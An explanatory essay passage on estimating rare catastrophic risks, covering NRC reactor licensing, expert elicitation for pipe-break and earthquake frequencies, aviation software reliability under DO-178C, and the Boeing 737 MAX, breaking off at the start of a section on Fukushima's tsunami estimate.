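The NRC's older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, were developed around water-cooled reactors. They require an applicant with a very different design to show by analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these that each safety feature will work, or else to test a prototype. From the mid-2000s the agency explored rules that made PRA more central, and its work with developers and the Department of Energy led to the Licensing Modernization Project. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says the project provided methods that suit any technology.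 Under that approach, a developer plots the frequency of each accident sequence against the radiation dose it would cause, down to frequencies of about 5 in 10 million per plant-year, and compares the points with a target curve. The developer must then assess defence in depth separately.

Congress told the NRC to write a rule for such reactors. The Commission affirmed that rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, amid what K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls a "wholesale revision" of NRC regulations under a presidential order. It took effect on 29 April. Applicants may use Part 53 or the older parts, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than either. Applicants who choose it therefore rely more on their own analysis. For a familiar reactor, prescriptive rules reflect decades of experience with what goes wrong,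 and a PRA can use measured failure rates. A new design has less operating experience and fewer measured failure rates, and its list of accident sequences is more likely to have gaps.

The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely, in defined circumstances, on earlier authorisations and testing by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Such tests can show that a fuel retains its radioactivity at high temperatures, or that a core cools itself without pumps, and engineers can use those results in their fault trees. But the tests provide very little direct evidence of how often a severe accident would happen. If a prototype runs for two years without a severe accident, the 95% confidence interval for the accident rate still includes rates above one a year.

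## Pipe breaks and earthquakes: using expert judgement as data

Every event tree for a reactor starts with the frequency of some first event. There is no useful count for two of the most important, a break in a large pipe that carries cooling water to the core and an earthquake strong enough to damage the plant. Rasmussen's team took its pipe-break rates mainly from oil and gas pipelines, according to a later NRC history. The NRC has since used expert elicitation to estimate both frequencies. Its experts' estimates for the rarest pipe breaks differed by factors of thousands or more, so the method of combining them had a large effect on the result.

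### Twelve experts on pipes

Every nuclear plant must be able to survive the sudden rupture of its largest cooling pipe. Engineers widely regard such a rupture as extremely unlikely, and the NRC wanted to know whether it could safely base its rules on a smaller break. To decide, it needed to estimate how often breaks of each size would occur. The operating record contained small breaks but no large ones, and models of crack growth were too complex and uncertain to fill the gap alone. The NRC therefore convened a panel of experts and published the results in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), usually known as NUREG-1829.

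The twelve panellists came from reactor manufacturers, a plant operator, American laboratories, engineering consultancies, and nuclear safety bodies in Sweden and Germany. At their first meeting they practised giving probabilities and divided the problem into parts. A few of them then calculated break frequencies for precisely described base cases. Each panellist chose a base case as a reference and estimated how many times more or less often other pipes and components would fail. For each ratio they had to give their reasons, a middle value, which the true ratio was equally likely to be above or below, and upper and lower bounds, each with a 5% chance that the true ratio lay beyond it. Staff interviewed each panellist for a day, and at a final meeting the panel saw the preliminary results and could revise their answers.

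Asking for ratios is useful because an engineer may know that one alloy cracks ten times as often as another, even with no idea whether a pipe breaks once in a million years. The drawback is that the base case becomes an anchor. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that people who start from a given value usually adjust too little from it, so he asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. In his example, a colleague says that the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When pressed, the colleague remembers that it once took 60 minutes and made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65.

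### How far apart the answers were

The panellists largely agreed that pipes were most likely to break at welds, and that the most likely causes were several kinds of corrosion and fatigue. Their numerical estimates differed much more. For the smallest breaks in pressurised-water reactors, where there were real data from burst steam-generator tubes, the highest median was only 8 times the lowest. For the largest breaks, the medians differed by a factor of about ten million. One panellist's 95th percentile was below everybody else's 5th percentile, and another's median was above everybody else's 95th. Without those two panellists, the medians differed by a factor of 100.

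The panellists were also probably overconfident. The NRC cites research in which ranges that people called 90% certain contained the truth only 30% to 70% of the time. Staff tried widening everybody's ranges to allow for this, but the harshest version gave three of the nine panellists a mean above 1 in 100 per year for a medium-sized break. At that rate, American pressurised-water reactors would already have had more than a dozen such breaks, and they had had none. Staff instead widened only the ranges that were narrower than the group's average, which at most roughly doubled the results. The research supports some correction, but it does not show how large the correction should be for breaks that nobody has seen.

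For the smallest breaks, the panel's figures can be compared with the operating record. For boiling-water reactors, the panel's mean was 6.5 in 10,000 per year and the observed frequency was 5.5 in 10,000. For pressurised-water reactors, the panel's figure was twice the observed one. This is a weak test, because many panellists had started from that record.

Several panellists also thought that poor safety practices could make breaks at a plant ten or more times as frequent, and they often cited the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. With the panel's approval, staff made no adjustment for this, because they expected regulators to catch badly run plants and because a few such plants would not change the break rate at a typical plant. They would raise the average, however, and if 5% of plants had ten times the usual rate, the fleet would have 45% more breaks.

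### Two ways to average

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of two events, one fairly common and one very rare. For each event, the arithmetic mean is the sum of their three estimates divided by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the estimates, which is the same as writing each estimate as a power of ten and averaging the exponents.

| | Common event | Rare event |
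|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second expert | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Third expert | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 million |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 86 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |

The choice of mean hardly matters for the common event, but the two means differ by a factor of 34 for the rare one, because experts' estimates differ by much larger ratios for things they have never seen. The arithmetic mean for the rare event is only slightly more than a third of the first expert's estimate. If the third expert said 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in 100 million, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 22 million. A single very high estimate can therefore dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single very low one can greatly reduce the geometric mean.

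The pipe panel's results show the same effect. These are its mean frequencies for boiling-water reactors, before the correction for overconfidence:

| Break at least as wide as | Geometric mean, per year | Arithmetic mean, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 710 | 2.5 |
| 1⅞ inches | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 2,400 | 3.8 |
| 3¼ inches | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 14 |
| 7 inches | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 41 |
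| 18 inches | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 190,000 | 4.5 |
| 41 inches | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 36 million | 8.6 |

One panellist, whose estimate for 7-inch breaks was about a hundred times the others', caused most of the gap at that size. He thought corrosion cracks in the large recirculation pipes were nearly as likely to end in a big break as in a small one. The ratio falls again at 18 inches because his argument did not extend to breaks that large. How much the averaging matters therefore depends on whether somebody on the panel has an unusual theory, as well as on how rare the event is.

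The NRC used the geometric mean for its summary figures because it stayed close to the panel's median and no extreme answer dominated it. This is reasonable if the experts are like instruments that measure the same quantity with random errors. But if they hold rival theories and the assessor does not know which is true, probability theory requires a weighted arithmetic mean. If the other experts agree with each other and the assessor gives the dissenter a 10% chance of being right, the assessor's estimate should be about eleven times the majority's figure. The Lewis group had mocked Rasmussen's team for taking a geometric mean of two extreme models of control-rod failure, and the same objection applies to a panel whose members disagree about how pipes fail.

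The NRC did not recommend a single set of figures for every purpose. Its staff considered all the versions when they proposed a new break size, and the agency left other users to judge which suited their application. This approach honestly reflects the uncertainty, but an operator who wants a requirement relaxed has an obvious reason to prefer the lower set.

### Two earthquake studies for the same plants

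For earthquakes, a regulator needs to know how often shaking of a given strength will hit a site, down to frequencies of 1 in 10,000 per year and below. East of the Rocky Mountains, where most American reactors stand, large earthquakes are rare and written records go back only a few centuries. An analyst must estimate where and how often earthquakes start, and how much the shaking weakens on its way to the plant. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working for the industry, each used experts to make these estimates for the eastern plants.

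The NRC has since described significant differences among the experts within each study and between the two studies' mean results. Livermore's means were generally higher, often by a large factor, although the medians were much closer. Livermore had consulted individual specialists, including five on ground motion, while EPRI had used teams that worked from shared data. One of Livermore's ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did. His model had a fifth of the weight but accounted for most of the mean at many sites. For example, if four experts estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 and one estimates 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the highest estimate contributes 96% of it.

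Livermore's staff returned to their experts in the early 1990s with better questions, and the mean estimates fell considerably, towards EPRI's. Much of the original disagreement had come from how the two groups asked their questions and combined the answers.

### Proponents and evaluators

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then paid for a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to write common guidance. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis group. The committee deliberated for four years (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009, *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*). *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural, and it gave experts separate roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, usually their own. An evaluator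 must weigh all the models, including those of rivals. One person may do both at different times, but must know which role they are playing. Resource experts supply data, and an integrator combines the evaluations and takes responsibility for the result. Peer reviewers watch the process as it happens.

The guidelines describe four levels of study, which increase in cost and complexity:

| Level | How the study works |
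|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the published models and weighs them |
| 2 | The integrator also consults the models' proponents and other specialists |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together in workshops to debate their models |
| 4 | A panel of experts evaluates the models, and a facilitator combines their judgements |

At every level, the study should represent the centre, body and range of the views that the informed technical community would hold if it had studied the question. Later NRC guidance refers instead to technically defensible interpretations, which makes it clearer that the aim is not a poll. Under these rules, Livermore's fifth expert would have had to explain his model to his critics and then say how much weight their models deserved. An extreme model could still enter the result, but it would no longer automatically receive a fifth of the weight. Budnitz and colleagues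 hoped that good debate would make equal weights fair, but they allowed the integrator to use unequal weights if it did not.

This guards against a careless outlier, but it also makes it easier to dismiss an outlier who is right. If the whole community has overlooked something, a study that represents its views perfectly will omit it too. The National Research Council reviewed the guidelines and called their contributions substantial, but noted that they concentrate on eliciting and combining opinions and contain much less on how to calculate the hazard from those opinions.

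SSHAC relies on open debate, but in the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts never meet. They answer questionnaires separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, so that nobody defers to the most senior or loudest person. In an early exercise, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and after several rounds they were within about a factor of two. Nobody could check whether the final answers were more accurate than the first. Experts can converge because they have learned from each other or because they are uncomfortable disagreeing with the group.

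### Cooke's method: weights from test scores

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts and weighting their judgements by the results. His procedure, called the classical model, starts with seed questions, often about ten, on quantities from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, and the experts do not. For each quantity the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

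The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, by calculating

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

D is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would get a D at least this large by chance. With n seed questions, the analyst calculates the score by comparing 2nD with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

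Suppose that, of ten true answers, one falls below Anna's ranges, one falls above, and four fall in each middle bin. Her calibration score is 0.83. Ben gives narrower ranges, and five of the ten answers fall outside them, two below and three above. Of the other five, two fall in one middle bin and three in the other. His score is 0.014.

An expert could score well on calibration alone by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the plausible range. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to any expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. If Ben's information score is twice Anna's and both pass the cutoff, Ben gets about 3% of the weight and Anna 97%. Calibration scores can differ by orders of magnitude,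 while information scores usually differ much less, so giving narrow ranges does little to make up for poor calibration. The final estimate is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but those comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights.

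Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, made this criticism in 2008. He took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Cooke replied that the test was biased against his method, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combination tested on that question.

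Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used larger splits, setting the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and testing them on the other 20%, for every possible split. On the product of accuracy and information, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. That is much stronger evidence than Clemen's 9 out of 14. However, the advantage came from information. The performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but only about 75% as statistically accurate.

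That trade-off is good for many decisions but may be bad for catastrophes, because a range that leaves out the true value does more harm to someone guarding against a rare disaster than a range that is too wide.

### From ordinary questions to rare events

Seed questions must have known answers, so they cannot ask about events that have never happened. An analyst might test pipe experts on leak rates or crack depths, then use the resulting weights to estimate the frequency of a complete rupture. The pipe panel gives some reason to doubt that experts who do well on the first kind of question will do well on the second. Its members gave similar answers about small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, where they had data, but their answers about the largest breaks differed by a factor of millions. Because their answers about small breaks were so similar, a test on those could hardly have shown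 which experts to believe about large ones.

Ten seed questions also test only the middle and near edges of an expert's distribution, while the risk of a catastrophe often depends on the 99.9th percentile or beyond. To show with 95% confidence that the true value exceeds an expert's 99.9th percentile no more than once in a thousand times, the expert would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a single miss (by the rule of three, 3/n), which is more than any panel will answer.

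Failure on seed questions is more informative than success. If an expert's ranges miss half the answers on familiar quantities, she has given no reason to trust her judgement about unfamiliar ones. An expert who passes has shown that she can judge her own uncertainty where data exist, but she may still be badly wrong elsewhere.

People are often overconfident even when the facts are clear. Morgan shows results from 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in which people gave ranges that should have missed the truth only 2% of the time. The ranges were consistently too narrow. Physicists were also overconfident about the speed of light, even though it is a constant they could measure repeatedly with instruments. For more than two decades, the stated uncertainty around its recommended value excluded the best value known today.

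There is also little evidence about the rest of the procedure. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the choices an analyst has to make, such as whom to ask and in what form, and for almost all of them found little empirical support for recommending one option over another.

### When not to ask

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, accepts elicitation as a useful addition to other evidence but not as a cheap replacement for research. If a decision can wait for an experiment, somebody should do the experiment. He also thinks elicitation requires experts who can make predictions about the subject, and that knowing a great deal about it does not guarantee this ability. He has more confidence in experts when the answer depends on physical facts and well-tested models than when it depends on how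 people and societies behave. By that standard, it is reasonable to ask experts how a crack will grow in a steel pipe, but much less reasonable to ask them how well managers will maintain the pipe over the next 35 years or how often attackers will use AI.

Like Paté-Cornell, he objects to describing probabilities with adjectives. When members of an EPA scientific advisory board put numbers on proposed wording for the agency's cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude from member to member. The highest they would call "not likely" varied by more than five, and the two ranges overlapped.

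Morgan generally prefers not to combine experts' judgements. If the experts rely on different theories, the average may represent nobody's opinion, so he would show the decision-maker each expert's distribution. A regulator with a fixed threshold may find that unhelpful, because it must either grant or refuse a licence. But suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and the three experts in the table above estimated the rare event. The plant would pass on two of the estimates and fail on the first expert's. It would pass on the geometric mean of all three but fail on the arithmetic mean. If the regulator saw the estimates separately, it would know to find out why the first expert was worried.

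## Aircraft software: requiring a process where no failure rate can be shown

Modern airliners depend on software to move their control surfaces, run their engines and warn their pilots. Aviation regulators limit any failure that could destroy an aircraft to about one per billion flight hours, but nobody can test software for long enough to show that it meets that limit. Experts gave the NRC an estimate for pipes, but aviation regulators concluded that no method would give them a trustworthy failure rate for software, so they regulate how companies write it.

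### Where one in a billion comes from

American regulations sort aircraft failure conditions by severity and require the worst to be the rarest. A catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains this as a condthat nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. That is a probability of about 1 in 10⁹ (a billion) per flight hour.

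The figure dates from the certification of Concorde and the British rules that followed it. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That left 1 in 10 million for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

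10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The first two inputs were rough estimates, and the regulators chose the third for convenience. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, still thought the result reasonable. They pointed out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering a given failure at least once in 30 years (about 100 million flight hours). If the aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would have about ten crashes on average over that period.

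The limit has always come with other requirements. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force until August 2024, also required designers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely that was. This deterministic requirement forces designers to provide backups. Two independent channels that each fail once in 30,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA does not accept such a calculation as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

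### Three billion hours

As on the Shuttle, backup computers that run identical programs share any programming error. Software faults are present from the first day rather than developing through wear, and each stays hidden until a flight produces the combination of inputs that exposes it. Because those inputs vary unpredictably, engineers can still assign software a failure rate. If each input has a chance p of causing a failure and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−Kpt).

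In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate. They considered a system with a 1 in 10⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

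The aviation limit is per hour rather than per ten-hour flight, so it is ten times less demanding. By the zero-event bound, showing with 95% confidence that a program meets it takes about 3 billion hours without a failure:

| Copies running at once | Years of failure-free testing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 |
| 10 | 34,200 |
| 1,000 | 342 |
| 10,000 | 34 |

Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. If one failed, the engineers would correct the fault and then have a new program to test. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a correction can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

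Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. They used Bayes' theorem with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. The chance of running for a further t hours without a failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion. The Jeffreys prior would raise the 50% chance to 71%, but the required test would still be far too long. Anyone who wants to claim a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must have believed the claim almost as strongly before the test.

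### Shortcuts that fall short

Engineers normally find and fix faults as they test, so they can plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

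Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so further gains in reliability take much more testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command-and-control system whose average time between failures reached 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 units after 74,364. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

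Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they would fail together, as they do for pumps. Butler and Finelli described an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult problems.

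Experiments like this can detect shared failures only when they are fairly common. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would be a thousand times less safe than its designers thought, yet a century of testing would probably not produce a single joint failure.

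Faster computers have since made it practical to simulate very long tests, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Engineers must then trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct. If the simulator leaves out the conditions that would expose a fault, even a billion simulated hours won't reveal it.

### Levels instead of rates

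DO-178, the industry's software standard, sets no maximum probability of software error. Methods for setting one were considered, but none was found reliable enough for certification. The current edition, DO-178C, assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Engineers call the work at each level development assurance.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
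|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, writing requirements, tracing each line of code to a requirement, reviewing and testing. At higher levels, people other than the author must do more of the checking. Level A also has the strictest rule about test coverage. If a program acts only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, for example, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes what the program does, which takes three tests.

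An analyst drawing a fault tree for the aircraft enters failure rates for its sensors, wiring and processors, but none for software errors. The limits in the table therefore apply to the hardware, and for software they determine only how much care the developer must take. The FAA accepts this for complex systems because engineers cannot test every possible state.

British nuclear regulators instead accepted that software has a failure rate and limited how low a designer could assume it to be. Littlewood and Strigini cited draft guidance from 1991 that set the limit for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate safety system. This approach is harder to apply to an aircraft whose pilots can control it only through the software.

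### Does the process deliver the rate?

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the aviation approach was to demand a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove that software met it, accept "some other, insufficient method of certification." As of 2011, they had still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices produced safer software. For example, developers had better tools for proving mathematically that a program had some property, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

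The permitted probability of failure falls by a factor of 10,000 between Level C and Level A, while the number of objectives rises from 62 to 71. The nine additional objectives are demanding, but no published data show that they make software 10,000 times more reliable.

A developer's record cannot show that a new program meets the one-in-a-billion limit either. If a method had produced ten programs and all ten met the limit, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. But nobody could have checked whether the first ten met it.

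Defenders of the process point to the record of aircraft in service. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because experience shows that the resulting safety is acceptable. That record is good evidence that the whole system works, including its backups, pilots and maintenance crews, but weaker evidence about any one program. A new program has no record of its own, and even a fleet that flies 100 million hours without a software disaster has a zero-event bound of about 1 in 33 million per hour, which is 30 times the limit.

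Some people used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the existing approach, reasoning that regulators could hardly demand an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, and thought regulators should state openly how confident they were and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Ashmore (2014), a researcher at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, added a practical objection in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all, so standards will not require it, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

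Littlewood and Strigini's alternative was to treat good practice as evidence that software has no faults at all, which they called its "probability of perfection". Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so they bear more directly on that probability than on a failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no dangerous faults, and assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it had some. Let x be the chance that a faulty program would run through a given period without failing. After one clean period, the chance of another of the same length is

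(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The lowest value of this expression is 97%, at x ≈ 0.49. The assessor's confidence therefore makes the probability much higher than an even chance, even on the most pessimistic assumption about x. This is a simple example of conservative Bayesian reasoning.

On these assumptions, the fleet has at least a 90% chance of getting through its whole life without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about the same chance of avoiding a given failure for 30 years if that failure occurs once in a billion hours. By this measure, 90% confidence that the software is perfect is as good as meeting the limit. However, the two differ when things go wrong, because a program with a serious fault could cause several crashes before anyone identified it.

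The assessor still has to justify the 90%, and reviewers can disagree about it. A City University thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, suggests that very conservative results can at least help regulators question claims that rest on less rigorous reasoning. Confidence in perfection also helps only if the developers were right about what the program should do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

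Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS activated when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

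Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as a major failure condition in normal flight and as a hazardous one during an extreme manoeuvre. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds, though their manual did not explain MCAS. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so Boeing's classification allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

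The classification therefore depended on how pilots would behave. Regulators allow a major failure to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. If a failure occurs that often and one crew in 100 doesn't respond in time, the aircraft will crash about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew identify the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tail. The next day, the same aircraft took off with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and all 189 people aboard died. The first flight was a precursor in the same sense as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

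On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In early December, the agency's analysts estimated that if Boeing left the software unchanged, there would be 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, or one every two or three years. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year later.

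If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 to 45 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one in roughly 28 to 42 million flight hours. That rate is at least 24 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. But only about 300 aircraft were in service that winter, and most of the predicted crashes would come much later, when thousands were flying. At the same rate, the chance of another crash within the next four or five months was about 1%, which makes the FAA's decision to wait for new software easier to understand.

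On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it on 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so. By then, the 737 MAX had crashed twice in roughly a million flight hours, a rate about 2,000 times the limit and more than 50 times the rate in the FAA's estimate.

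Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but a gap this large is unlikely to be bad luck. The FAA's estimate depended heavily on the figure of 99 crews in 100, for which the agency had little data. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. The pilots on both fatal flights had to deal with those alarms while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

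MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so better programming would not have prevented the accidents. DO-178C can require a developer to check that code meets its requirements, but those checks would not have shown that the requirements were dangerous if the assessment behind them relied on a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond.

### What changed

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over company employees who do certification work on its behalf. The act also led the FAA to emphasize more strongly that manufacturers should document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

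In August 2024, the FAA revised the rule on failure conditions and replaced its guidance from 1988. Many of the changes came from working groups that had begun long before the accidents. The rule itself now bans single failures that would be catastrophic. It also limits latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a backup can fail unnoticed, the chance that it is already broken should normally be no more than 1 in 1,000. The part it backs up may then fail at most once in a million flight hours, so the two would fail together at most once in a billion flight hours.

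The guidance also says that when a manufacturer lacks the data to validate an important assumption, it should add a safety margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. For a new kind of system, the manufacturer can later relax some of this caution based on experience in service, for example by inspecting a part less often.

The guidance covers pilots in more detail than software, for which it still relies on DO-178. Manufacturers must check that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and consider what would happen if the crew did the wrong thing or nothing. In complex cases, they may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight.

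However, the FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. A manufacturer may assume that the crew's response succeeds if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. In a fault tree, that amounts to a failure probability of zero, although the FAA's own analysts had used 1 in 100 for the 737 MAX.

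## Fukushima: a tsunami estimate that the regulator did not act on

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water covered ground 10 metres above sea level and cut off nearly all the electric power, and three reactors melted down. Japanese government seismologists had published a probability for large tsunamis on this coast in 2002. In 2008 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used their work to calculate a wave of 15.7 metres. TEPCO built no defences against it, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not order it to. Other experts doubted the seismologists' main assumption, and Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether a disputed estimate obliged anyone to act.

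### A design height from a short record

When the government licensed the first reactor in 1966, TEPCO based the plant's design tsunami height on tide measurements at Onahama, a port about 50 kilometres to the south. The gauge had run for less than two decades, and its highest reading was 3.1 metres, from the 1960 tsunami from Chile. TEPCO put the reactor buildings on ground at 10 metres and the seawater pumps, which carried away the reactors' heat, at 4 metres.

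The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) gave the industry a common procedure. Engineers take the largest known earthquake in each stretch of sea floor, vary the position and angle of the fault in a computer model, and design for the highest resulting wave. TEPCO's figure rose to 5.7 metres in 2002 under this deterministic requirement, and newer data raised it to 6.1 metres in 2009.

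Varying the fault allows for errors about known earthquakes. But the engineers assumed that no great earthquake would occur near the deep-sea trench where none had been recorded, and they had no record of one off Fukushima. They therefore assigned that stretch a risk of zero, just as an assessor does with untested solvents by leaving them out of a total.

### Three earthquakes in 400 years

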